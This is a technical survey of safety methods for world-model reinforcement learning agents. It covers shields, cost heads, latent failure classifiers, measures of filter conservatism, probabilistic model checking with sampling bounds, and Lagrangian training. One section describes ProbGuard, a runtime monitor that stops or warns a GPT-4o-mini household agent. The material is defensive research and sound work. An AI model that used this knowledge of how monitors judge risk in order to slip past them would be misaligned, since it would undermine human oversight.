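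Goodall and Belardinelli argue, but do not show experimentally, that predicting a numerical cost instead of using a yes-or-no classifier lets the model spread its uncertainty over consecutive states. If the model expects a crash but can't tell whether it will come at step 12 or step 13, it can predict a cost of $C/2$ at each, and the total is still $C$. A classifier that gives each step a 50% chance might flag both steps or neither, depending on its threshold.

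Each formula in AMBS describes a single state, for example "no collision, and stopped if there is a red light", so AMBS only needs to remember whether a violation has already happened. An additional head does this by predicting violations and treating each one as the end of the episode, so that later costs don't count. This is in effect a two-state automaton that cannot leave the violation state once it enters it.

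### Where to keep the countdown

Tracking a deadline requires more memory than that. In *Seaquest*, the frame on the screen does not show how many steps ago the submarine picked up a diver. The deep-learning version of RECREG relies on the recurrent network for this memory. While the agent plays the real game, a program runs the automaton alongside it and records a cost whenever the automaton is in a violated state. The agent stores this cost with its experience, but not the automaton state that produced it. The cost head learns to predict the cost from the latent state. During training, its errors pass back through the recurrent network, which pushes $h_t$ to retain information that helps predict a missed deadline. Goodall and Belardinelli do not build the product in this version, and both policies take only the latent state as input.

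Averaged over five training runs, the violation rate on the 30-step rule was 0.00025, compared with 0.0018 for DreamerV3 without a constraint. Returns were similar, at about 2,700 and 2,440 respectively. The low violation rate is only indirect evidence that the latent state holds the countdown, because a submarine that surfaced often without tracking the countdown would also miss few deadlines.

The alternative is to give the model the automaton's state explicitly. The designer would train heads to predict the individual labels, such as *diver* and *surface*. During an imagined rollout, a program would pass the predicted labels to the automaton and give the automaton's state to the policies as an extra input. Goodall and Belardinelli do not compare the two designs, so the choice depends on how each can fail.

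Explicit memory counts exactly, while learned memory has to be trained to count from a signal that appears only when the agent misses a deadline, which a careful agent seldom does. Learned memory is also limited by the length of its training sequences. RECREG trains on sequences of 64 steps, so the error from a missed 200-step deadline could not pass back to the event that started the countdown. Changing a 30-step deadline to 20 steps is also easier with explicit memory, because the label heads stay valid and only the automaton and the policies need to change. With learned memory, the designer has to compute new verdicts for the stored experience and retrain the cost head.

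On the other hand, explicit memory makes label errors permanent. Suppose a label head wrongly predicts contact on 1% of safe steps, independently at each step. In a 50-step rollout, the length RECREG uses for the *Seaquest* deadline, the automaton would have about a 39% chance of wrongly entering Violated. A missed label is just as bad, because the countdown never starts. The robot also has to recognise the labels while it operates to keep its automaton in the correct state, whereas RECREG's cost head needs them only for training.

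Explicit memory looks like the better choice for long deadlines or rules that may change, provided the labels are easy to recognise. Learned memory suits short deadlines with labels that are available only during training. A designer could also combine the two by training a head to predict the automaton's memory state as well as its verdict. The recurrent network would then get a training signal at every step of every countdown, even when the agent meets the deadline.

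### Failures that are easier to recognise than to define

A cost head still needs a rule that turns labels into verdicts. For some failures nobody can write one. A person can see at once that a robot has spilled the contents of a bag, but would struggle to define a spill in terms of positions and distances. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learn the constraint from images that carry the label safe or unsafe. They train a failure classifier $\ell$, which gives each latent state a score, positive for safe and negative for failure. Writing $E(o)$ for the latent state of observation $o$, the loss is

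$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{safe}}\max\big(0,\;m-\ell(E(o))\big)\;+\;\frac{1}{N_{\text{unsafe}}}\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{unsafe}}\max\big(0,\;m+\ell(E(o))\big)$$

A safe image adds nothing to the loss once its score is at least $m$, and an unsafe one adds nothing once its score is at most $-m$. The margin $m$ must be positive, because with $m = 0$ a classifier that scored every image zero would have no loss despite having learned nothing. The loss averages safe and unsafe images separately, so 100 images of spills have the same total weight as 10,000 images of an intact bag.

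In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues trained this classifier together with the world model on 2,000 recorded drives with random actions. For a robot arm handling a bag of sweets, they trained the world model first and the classifier afterwards. The classifier detects only failures that have already happened. Their latent safety filter, a shield that estimates from the latent state whether failure can still be avoided, uses the classifier's scores to identify which earlier states lead to failure.

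A new constraint needs a new classifier. A robot that sweeps objects across a table may have to keep them out of one corner today and a different corner tomorrow. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user define the constraint at run time with a single image of the outcome to avoid. The system encodes this image as a latent state $z_c$ and treats the current latent state $z$ as a failure if the two are similar enough:

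$$\text{failure if}\quad\cos\big(g(z),\,g(z_c)\big)\ge\kappa$$

Here $g$ is a small network called the projector, and the cosine compares the directions of its two outputs. Conformal calibration sets the threshold $\kappa$ from held-out pairs of images that the designer has marked as similar. Agrawal and colleagues train the filter using randomly chosen images from the world model's data as the constraint, to prepare it for any image a user might supply.

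The projector made the filter much more accurate. In a simulated driving task with 50 constraint images, the filter had to distinguish states from which the car could still avoid the forbidden place from those in which it was too late. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of state, was 94% with the projector and 76% when it compared the raw latent states. A filter trained for one fixed place scored 97% on that place. Comparing raw latent states is less accurate because two images can resemble each other in ways unrelated to the constraint. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector to match the distance between the car's true positions in pairs of images, so it learned to respond to position.

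However, a representation that helps measure similarity can make control worse. When the filter received only the projector's outputs for the current state and the constraint, its safety policy kept the car safe from only 50% of the starting states where safety was possible. With the original latent states as inputs, the figure was 92%. The projector had discarded the car's heading, which affects where the car will go next but not its current position.

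Another test used a real robot arm that swept objects with a brush, replaying 30 recorded sweeps that headed for forbidden regions. With the filter running, less than 2% of the states fell inside the region shown in the image. Three filters, each trained for one fixed region, could not protect regions that lay between those three.

AnySafe saves the user from writing a formula, but the designer decides in advance which differences between images matter by choosing what the projector learns. In the tabletop task, the projector learned the positions of the objects, which required 300 labelled recordings. The method also assumes that the constraint image was in the world model's training data. An image can only forbid a situation, so a deadline such as "within 30 steps" would still need an automaton.

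### Whether the latent state keeps the hazard

Cost heads and failure classifiers both take the latent state as input, so neither can recover information the encoder has left out. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, any filter that relies on that state must treat a given action the same way in both. A filter that seldom accepts dangerous actions will then reject safe ones too.

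Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much of this over-caution comes from the latent state. They start from recorded transitions, each consisting of a latent state, an action and a label for the outcome, safe or hazardous. Latent states are continuous, so two recorded ones almost never coincide exactly. Mootz and colleagues therefore sort them into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 bins, and call each combination a cell. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard:

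$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose three cells hold 50 safe transitions and no hazards, 30 safe transitions and one hazard, and 20 safe transitions and 40 hazards. The overlap is $D_0=(30+20)/100=50\%$. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must accept none of the recorded hazards has to refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe transitions there. It therefore refuses at least a share $D_0$ of the safe transitions, and exactly that share if it refuses no other cells.

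Their experiment uses a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. In each episode a block sits in one of the seven free cells of the maze. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's own position and speed readings. The data are 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions. Mootz and colleagues label an action hazardous when it, or the braking that follows it, brings the ball into contact with the block or a wall. This happened in about 17% of cases. Mootz and colleagues compared three places for the safety labels to enter:

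- **On top of the world model.** The world model trains without labels, and a classifier then learns from its latent state, which the planner also uses.
- **Inside the world model.** A label predictor adds its loss to the world model's training, so planner and filter share a latent state that the labels helped to shape.
- **Beside the world model.** A separate, smaller encoder learns from the labels alone, and the planner keeps the original world model.

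Each design's filter was calibrated to accept about 2% of hazards, so the filters differ mainly in how many safe actions they reject.

| | On top | Inside | Beside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
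| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder prevented most of these contacts without reducing the share of goals reached.

A further test shows why the other two designs did worse. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and the same action. Only the block's position differed, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on top of the world model classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs. The block was visible in the images but had practically no effect on the world model's latent state. The filter classified 10% of the pairs correctly when the world model was trained with the labels, and 86% with the separate encoder. A designer could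 test a deadline constraint in the same way, by taking two histories that end in the same image with different numbers of steps left and checking whether the cost head's predictions differ.

The row on block hazards shows that average error rates can be misleading. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, but the one on top of the world model accepted 15% of those that the block caused. The calibrated rate is an average over all hazards, so good performance near walls can hide the fact that a filter misses almost all hazards of a rarer kind.

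The overlap is useful only for comparing latent states at the same number of clusters. With 200 clusters instead of 100, it fell to about 0.85, 0.80 and 0.37. It is also not a lower limit on the share of safe actions that a trained filter refuses, because the filter can make different decisions within a cell. A filter can therefore refuse only 30% of safe actions even when its latent state has an overlap of 0.96. Refusals also depend on more than what the latent state contains. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same type of classifier the true state, including the block's position, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder's 20 numbers. That encoder seems to help partly by presenting the information in a form that a small classifier can use.

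The ranking is tentative, partly because it comes from one environment and one world model. In the planner test, the filter beside the world model used a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions, and the filter let through more wall contacts than the others. Mootz and colleagues trained each version of the world model only once and gave the safety labels a weight of one in the joint loss. A larger weight might have preserved more information about the block. The world model also learns by predicting its next latent state and the actions between states, without reconstructing images. The block never moves and affects the ball only on contact, so a model can do both tasks well without encoding it. DreamerV3 has to reconstruct the whole image, so encoding a block of that size should reduce its loss somewhat.

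### Hazards the camera cannot show

A separate encoder can recover image information that the world model dropped, but it can't supply information missing from the image itself. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two forms of this problem, each with a real robot arm. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the constraint is being violated now. In a prediction gap, they show a violation once it happens but give too little warning beforehand.

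In the test of the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With a filter that received both colour and infrared images, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials when the filter received only colour images.

To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and had to avoid spilling. The camera could clearly show spilled rice but not whether the bottle was full. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once.

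Kim and colleagues propose a check for estimation gaps that needs no robot trials. It measures how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$, as a share of the uncertainty at the outset:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which is highest when safe and unsafe are equally common, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once the observation is known. The ratio is 0 if the observation gives no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's output provides an estimate, with its prediction error used in place of $H(Y\mid X)$. This can only underestimate the ratio, so a low value may also mean that the encoder's output contains information that a linear classifier can't extract.

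For the wax, the ratio was 0.22 with the colour camera and 0.80 with infrared. The gap in accuracy was much smaller, 87% against 97%, because most of the images were safe and a classifier can score well by nearly always answering "safe". For the rice, the ratio was 0.96 with the colour camera, since spilled rice is easy to see. The ratio therefore can't detect a prediction gap. To detect one, Kim and colleagues compare 16-step imagined rollouts with what really happened. Even this comparison can mislead if it is averaged over all cases. On the rice task, the camera-only and touch-equipped models had almost identical overall F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall), at 0.988 and 0.991, and the difference showed only in the cases where the two models disagreed.

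The obvious remedy is to add the missing sensor. If fitting it to every robot is too expensive, it can still be used during training. Kim and colleagues trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images contained no more information about temperature than before, and the ratio was still only 0.15, but the model had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax. Its filter therefore selected the right action but timed it less precisely, lifting the pan earlier than the filter with infrared input and at more variable temperatures.

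For the rice, they kept the camera-only model and used conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills to lower the predicted spill risk at which the controller stops pouring. The threshold was 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the one with touch. Both controllers then spilled in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the target of 12%. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the controller with touch completed the movement in 60% of trials and the camera-only controller in 18%. The camera-only controller thus came close to its safety target by stopping most pours, with little distinction between full and empty bottles.

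## Computing the chance of a violation inside the model

Once the world model includes the requirement, as product states or through a cost head, a designer can compute the violation probability, the chance that a given policy breaks the requirement within a given number of steps. Exact model checking calculates this probability from a table of transition probabilities. Statistical model checking estimates it by sampling imagined rollouts and counting the violations. Both methods measure the risk in the model, and the real risk may be higher.

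### Working backwards through the product

Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability that an agent in product state $x$, following policy $\pi$, reaches an unsafe product state within $k$ steps. With no steps left, $V_0(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For larger $k$, unsafe states keep the value 1, and every other state takes the average value of its possible successors:

$$V_k(x)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\sum_{x'}P^\otimes(x'\mid x,a)\,V_{k-1}(x')$$

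The program computes $V_1$ for every state, then $V_2$, and so on up to the chosen horizon. This is backward induction.

In the delivery robot example, the robot brakes whenever a countdown is running, and each attempt fails with probability 0.1. For a single warning, the first backward step gives "One step left" a violation probability of 0.1. The second gives "Two steps left" a probability of $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, which matches the 1% per warning found earlier. If the robot gets 20 independent warnings while moving in an episode, the chance of at least one violation is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

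Suppose the robot learned its model mostly on dry floors, and the model estimates the chance of a successful stop at 0.95 instead of the true 0.90. The same calculation gives $0.05^2=0.25\%$ per warning and $1-0.9975^{20}$, or about 4.9%, per episode. A designer with a 5% limit would approve a robot that breaks the rule in 18% of its episodes. The whole error comes from that one probability. Because a violation takes two failures in a row, halving the failure rate divides the risk per warning by four. With a three-step deadline, the model would understate that risk by a factor of eight.

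Exact checking takes little computation when the states fit in a table. The warehouse model with a 30-step charging deadline had at most 32,000 product states. If each has four actions and each action has four possible outcomes, one backward step takes 512,000 multiplications and a 1,000-step episode takes about 500 million, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Goodall and Belardinelli do this calculation in the version of RECREG that estimates $P$ by counting transitions. Another version has no model and learns the values $V_k$ directly from experience, with a separate table for each number of steps left.

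DreamerV3's latent state contains a vector of real numbers, so a program cannot enumerate the possible states, but it can still sample them.

### Counting violations in sampled rollouts

A sampling-based check simulates $m$ rollouts from the current latent state and estimates the probability of a violation as the fraction of rollouts that violate the requirement. AMBS follows the task policy throughout each rollout, while RECREG takes one proposed action and then follows the backup policy, so the two systems estimate different probabilities.

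Let $p$ be the model's true violation probability and $\hat p$ the share of violations in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of $m$ independent values between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by $\epsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p-p|\ge\epsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

To keep this chance under $\delta$, set the right-hand side to at most $\delta$ and solve for $m$:

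$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Goodall and Belardinelli state this as Theorem 1 of the AMBS paper, assuming for the moment that the model is perfect. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a robot with a camera needs no more rollouts than a small grid. But halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ takes four times as many rollouts.

Their Atari experiments used 512 rollouts with a tolerance of 0.09, a horizon of 30 steps and a maximum violation probability of 10%. With a perfect model, the chance that the estimate is off by more than the tolerance is at most $2e^{-2\times512\times0.09^2}$, or about 0.0005. Subtracting the tolerance from the maximum probability leaves 1%, so an action passes only if at most five of the 512 rollouts contain a violation.

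Hoeffding's inequality is very pessimistic for rare violations because it has to cover every value of $p$, including values near 50%, where samples vary most. An exact binomial calculation shows that five violations in 512 rollouts rule out a probability above about 2% with 95% confidence, so sampling error uses up little of the 0.09 tolerance. The difference is larger for tighter limits. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a violation probability to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 1.8 million rollouts. If the designer only wants to rule out a probability above 1%, 299 rollouts without a violation are enough. But good policies often fail this short test. A policy with a violation probability of 0.5% passes only about 22% of the time.

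### How model error grows with the horizon

More rollouts reduce the sampling error but not the errors in the model. A common measure of model error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to the same set of next states. For the robot's brakes, this distance is 0.05.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, work out how such errors build up. They track the overlap between two distributions over states, one from the environment and one from the model. If the distance is at most $\alpha$ in every state, each step preserves at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\alpha)^n$ of it remains after $n$ steps. In the product, an unsafe state stays unsafe, so a violation at any point shows in the final state. The two violation probabilities therefore satisfy

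$$|p_{\text{environment}}-p_{\text{model}}|\le1-(1-\alpha)^n\le n\alpha$$

This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result about predictions from imperfect models. Older versions of the lemma add up the errors of the individual steps, as $n\alpha$ does. With $\alpha=0.003$ and 1,000 steps, $n\alpha$ is 300%, which is meaningless for a probability. The tighter bound is 95%, which is a valid probability but still too loose to be useful.

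Theorem 2 of the AMBS paper extends Theorem 1 to a learned model by giving half the tolerance to model error and half to sampling error. Sampling to half the tolerance takes four times as many rollouts:

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With the published 512 rollouts, this formula's upper bound on the failure chance rises from 0.0005 to about 0.25. The theorem also requires $\alpha\le\epsilon/n=0.09/30=0.003$ per step.

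That limit is twice as large as it should be. The proof compares the distributions over states averaged across all $n$ steps, and since errors grow steadily, the average error is about half the final one. But a violation is permanent in the product, so only the final error matters. Lobel and Parr prove their bound is tight with a two-state example, which also applies here if the second state is unsafe. In the environment, the agent always stays in the safe state. In the model, it has a probability $\alpha$ at each step of moving to the unsafe state and staying there. With $\alpha=0.003$ and 30 steps, the real violation probability is 0 and the model's is 8.6%, well above the 4.5% set aside for model error. If the environment and the model are swapped, the real probability is 8.6% and the model's is 0. To keep model error within half the tolerance, the distance must be at most $\epsilon/(2n)$,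 or 0.0015 per step.

These are worst-case figures, and a particular model may do much better. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) starts its own version of the lemma from an exact identity. The error in a long-run prediction is the sum of the one-step errors along real episodes, with each error weighted by how much it changes the model's prediction. For the robot's brakes and a single warning, there are two terms:

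- At the first attempt, the model understates the chance of failure by 0.05. In the model, a failure here leads to a violation with probability 0.05, so this error contributes $0.05\times0.05=0.0025$.
- The robot needs a second attempt with probability 0.1. The model is again off by 0.05, and this time a failure is a violation, so the contribution is $0.1\times0.05=0.005$.

The total is 0.0075, exactly the difference between 1% and 0.25%. The simulation lemma's bound on this difference is 9.75%. Most of the error comes from the second attempt, although it happens only a tenth as often. A designer who can collect only limited data should therefore collect much of it in situations just short of a violation. The paper draws a similar lesson from Lobel and Parr's result that nobody can tighten the general bound further: improvements have to come from what the model learns to predict well.

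### How much experience the guarantees require

For an environment with a finite list of states, the simplest model is a table of counts. If action $a$ led from $s$ to $s'$ in 30 out of 100 attempts, the table gives it a probability of 0.3. Theorem 3 of the AMBS paper gives a number of visits that is enough to bring the total variation distance in one state under $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$:

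$$m\ge\frac{|S|^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||S|}{\delta}$$

The agent must have tried every action that the policy uses more than negligibly at least $m$ times in that state. On a grid where each action has only four possible outcomes, Goodall and Belardinelli note, $|S|$ can be 4 instead of the total number of states. With four actions, 95% confidence and $\alpha=0.003$, the formula gives

$$\frac{16}{0.003^2}\ln 640\approx11.5\text{ million}$$

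visits for each state and action. With the corrected limit of 0.0015 it is about 46 million. A warehouse with 1,000 states and four actions has 4,000 combinations. Even at the lower figure, a robot that makes five decisions a second would need about 290 years, assuming that it spread its visits evenly.

RECREG has a similar theorem, in which the number of visits grows as

$$\left(\frac{H^*}{\epsilon'}\right)^2|S|\,\ln\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

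where $H^*$ is the horizon and $\epsilon'$ the tolerance. The number of possible next states enters in proportion instead of as a square, which helps in large environments. With the constants from the proof, a distance of 0.0015 takes about 12 million visits per state and action, and this covers all 4,000 combinations at once.

However, RECREG compares the violation probability with a separate threshold at each step, and the tolerance has to be smaller than that threshold. Splitting 1% equally over 1,000 steps gives each step a threshold of 0.001%. With a 30-step horizon, the theorem then requires about 250 trillion visits for each state and action. No training run comes near that number, yet Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG met its safety target in almost all of their small environments, with exceptions mostly in the larger ones. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much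 data the method needs in practice, and success in these tests is not evidence that the theorem's conditions held.

RECREG's proof includes the same averaging step as the proof for AMBS. The exact-checking version is still sound because its margin is large enough to cover the difference. The version that samples rollouts needs a stricter limit on model error.

### What the training loss can show

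Counting visits doesn't work for latent states, because hardly any of them occurs twice. Theorem 4 of the AMBS paper instead bounds the model's error indirectly. If the latent state keeps everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state of the environment, then the divergence between the predicted and real next latent states is an upper limit on the divergence between the predicted and real next states of the environment. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. DreamerV3's dynamics loss is a divergence of this kind, so ordinary training works to lower this limit.

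The condition about the latent state is demanding. A model that leaves out an obstacle, as in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, could predict its next latent state perfectly and still be useless for estimating the chance of a collision.

Even when the latent state keeps the hazard, the model has to be extremely accurate. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) restates Theorem 2 using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which DreamerV3's loss uses and which also suits continuous states. The divergence must be at most $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$ in every state, which is 0.0000045 at the Atari settings. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, or 0.0015 here. The 2024 condition is therefore strict enough to avoid the problem in the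 earlier theorem.

DreamerV3 stops reducing its dynamics loss once the loss falls below 1 nat (the natural unit of information), which is more than 200,000 times the limit. Some of this loss may not be the model's error, because the loss compares the transition predictor with an encoder that has already seen the new observation. If the environment is random, even a perfect predictor has a positive loss. A loss near 1 nat therefore can't establish the accuracy that the theorem requires, though it doesn't prove that the model is bad.

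Goodall and Belardinelli call their assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, go further and argue that no realistic agent performs uniformly well across a large environment. They instead certify single transitions. They give an agent goals that depend on just one transition probability and infer from its choices what value it acts on. For the robot, this could mean certifying only the brakes. But their certificate takes the true probability as an input, so someone would still have to measure how well the brakes work.

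### Looking past the end of a rollout

A short rollout keeps model error down but misses later dangers. AMBS imagines 15 steps and checks for violations over 30, using a safety critic to cover the rest. The critic is a network that estimates the expected discounted cost of following the task policy from a given latent state. The total cost of a rollout is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{t-1}\hat c_t+\min(v_1,v_2)$$

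where $H$ is the number of imagined steps, $\hat c_t$ is the cost head's prediction, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the estimates of two separately trained critics for the last latent state. A violation at step $t$ costs $\gamma^{t-1}C$, so the least that a violation within $T$ steps can cost is $\gamma^{T-1}C$. If the total is below that, AMBS counts the rollout as safe. With $\gamma=0.997$ and $T=30$, the threshold is about $0.92C$.

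This test works for the imagined steps, where a violation either happens or doesn't, but it works badly for the critic, because the critic's output is an average over possible futures. Suppose a rollout ends in a state from which half of all futures lead to an immediate collision. An accurate critic gives a cost of about $0.5C$, which is below the threshold, so the rollout counts as safe. If all 512 rollouts ended in such states, AMBS would estimate the violation probability at zero when it is at least 50%. Violations beyond the last imagined step therefore affect the result only if they are nearly certain.

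A simple fix would be to score a rollout as 1 if it contains a violation and otherwise as the critic's estimate divided by $C$. Hoeffding's inequality would still apply, since each score would still be between 0 and 1.

Using the lower of the two critics' estimates adds to the optimism. Goodall and Belardinelli do this to keep the shield from being overcautious, but in a safety check, underestimates usually do more harm than overestimates. The critics also learn from imagined rollouts, so they inherit the model's errors, however far ahead they look. If the model puts the brakes' reliability at 95%, the critics' estimates will reflect the same figure.

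To account for violations far in the future, RECREG's theory assumes a finite horizon $H^*$ such that, if an action's chance of ever leading to a violation reaches the threshold, its chance of doing so within $H^*$ steps does too. Goodall and Belardinelli give the examples of a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop and a submarine that has stayed down too long, where any failure would come soon. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting $H^*$ to the longest distance from the automaton's starting state to a violated state.

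In an environment with finitely many states and a fixed policy, some such horizon almost always exists, but the designer may pick one that is too short. Suppose a robot has a 0.01% chance of touching somebody at every step. If it runs forever, it will certainly touch somebody, but the chance within 30 steps is only 0.3%. With a threshold of 1%, the robot would pass a 30-step check and fail only if the horizon were at least 101 steps. The automaton for "no contact" can go from its starting state to its violated state in a single step, so the rule of thumb doesn't help when the chance of a violation is small but constant at every step.

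Goodall and Belardinelli recommend raising $H^*$ until the agent is safe enough, and state that the only drawback of going beyond the minimum is more computing time. That is true if the environment's dynamics are known. In a learned model, a longer horizon also gives errors more time to build up, and by RECREG's theorem, doubling the horizon quadruples the number of visits required.

### Checking a language-model agent from its logs

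The same calculation can predict the behaviour of an agent whose policy nobody can write down. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a household agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. One example rule is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. *ProbGuard* describes each moment in the agent's logs by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether its time away has passed the limit. Each combination of facts is a state. Counting how often one state follows another gives a Markov chain, a model with transition probabilities but no actions, because the counts already reflect the agent's choices. In the stove example, the agent went from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "in the kitchen, stove on" in 31 of 184 recorded steps, or about 17%.

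A transition that never appears in the logs would get a probability of zero, which might be wrong. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore add one imaginary occurrence of every physically possible transition. If a state appears ten times in the logs and has three possible successors, a successor that never followed it gets a probability of $1/13$, or about 8%. The fewer times a state appears in the logs, the more probability this correction gives to its unobserved transitions.

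PRISM, a standard program for exact model checking, then computes the chance of staying safe from each state. While the agent works, a monitor looks up this number and intervenes if it is below a threshold. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built each chain from 30 recorded episodes and compared several settings:

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
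| Stop the agent when the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent when it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent when it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the 90% threshold prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but also most of the useful work. When the monitor instead added a warning to the agent's prompt, the agent still completed about four fifths as many tasks, and unsafe outcomes fell by about two thirds. These results are useful and took very little data, but they don't show that the probabilities are right. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that estimating the probabilities to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 episodes for the household tasks.

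They also tested the method on a simulated self-driving system, again with 30 recordings per scenario. It warned before every violation. It raised no false alarms at a threshold of 30%, but raised them in 75% of the safe test drives at 50% and in all of them at 70%. The risk computed from the chains was probably too high, though a drive can be dangerous and still end without an accident.

More logs would not fix a badly chosen set of states. In the stove example, the facts record whether the agent has been away for more than ten minutes, but not how long it has been away. An agent that left one minute ago is therefore in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, and the chain gives both the same chance of returning in time. The stove rule needs a countdown to distinguish them. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues solve this problem for driving rules with deadlines by adding a countdown automaton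 and checking the product.

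## Training and planning with the requirement in the objective

After estimating one policy's violation probability, a designer still needs a way to find a better policy. The most direct approach is to put the requirement into the objective the agent maximises, either as a penalty for violations during training or as a score for each imagined plan. The agent then searches for safe behaviour in the same way it searches for rewarding behaviour.

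### A price that rises until the limit is met

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its expected return $J(\pi)$ while keeping its expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ at or below a limit $d$. If the only cost is 1, charged the first time the agent enters an unsafe product state, then $J_c(\pi)$ is the probability of a violation, and a 1% limit means $d=0.01$.

The Lagrangian method combines the return and the limit in one objective by introducing a multiplier $\lambda$, the price of one unit of cost in units of reward:

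$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big[J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)\Big]$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ makes its score as low as one likes, so only policies within the limit can win. In practice the algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price with a step size $\mu$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\mu\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

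Suppose the delivery robot can choose between a fast policy, which delivers 10 parcels per episode with a violation probability of 5%, and a careful one, which delivers 8 with a probability of 0.5%. Each parcel is worth 1. The fast policy has the higher score until $\lambda$ reaches about 44.4. With $\mu=100$ and a 1% limit, each update under the fast policy raises $\lambda$ by 4. Starting from 0, $\lambda$ reaches 48 after 12 updates, and the robot switches to the careful policy. Each update then lowers $\lambda$ by 0.5. After eight updates $\lambda$ is 44, and the robot returns to the fast policy for one update.

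From then on, training repeats a cycle of one fast update and eight careful ones. The violation probability averages exactly 1% over the cycle, but neither policy has a violation probability of 1%. If training stops on the fast update, the designer will deploy the 5% policy. A neural network changes gradually and can settle between the two policies, so the swings are usually milder. Some versions of the method damp them further by making the penalty weight respond to how fast the violation probability is changing.

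### LAMBDA and SafeDreamer

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes LAMBDA, an agent that applies the Lagrangian method to imagined rollouts from an early version of Dreamer. Its world model predicts both reward and cost, with a separate critic for each. To guard against model errors, LAMBDA keeps an approximate probability distribution over the model's weights. It samples five models from this distribution, runs the same policy from the same latent state in each, and trains on the highest of the five returns and the highest of the five costs. Using the highest return encourages exploration, and using the highest cost leaves a margin for uncertainty in the model.

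For example, if the five versions predict costs of 12, 18, 20, 22 and 31 and the limit is 25, using the average of 20.6 would lower the penalty weight, but using the highest prediction raises it. However, if the real environment behaved like a sixth draw from the same distribution, its cost would still exceed all five predictions one time in six. And if all five versions miss a hazard, the method adds no caution.

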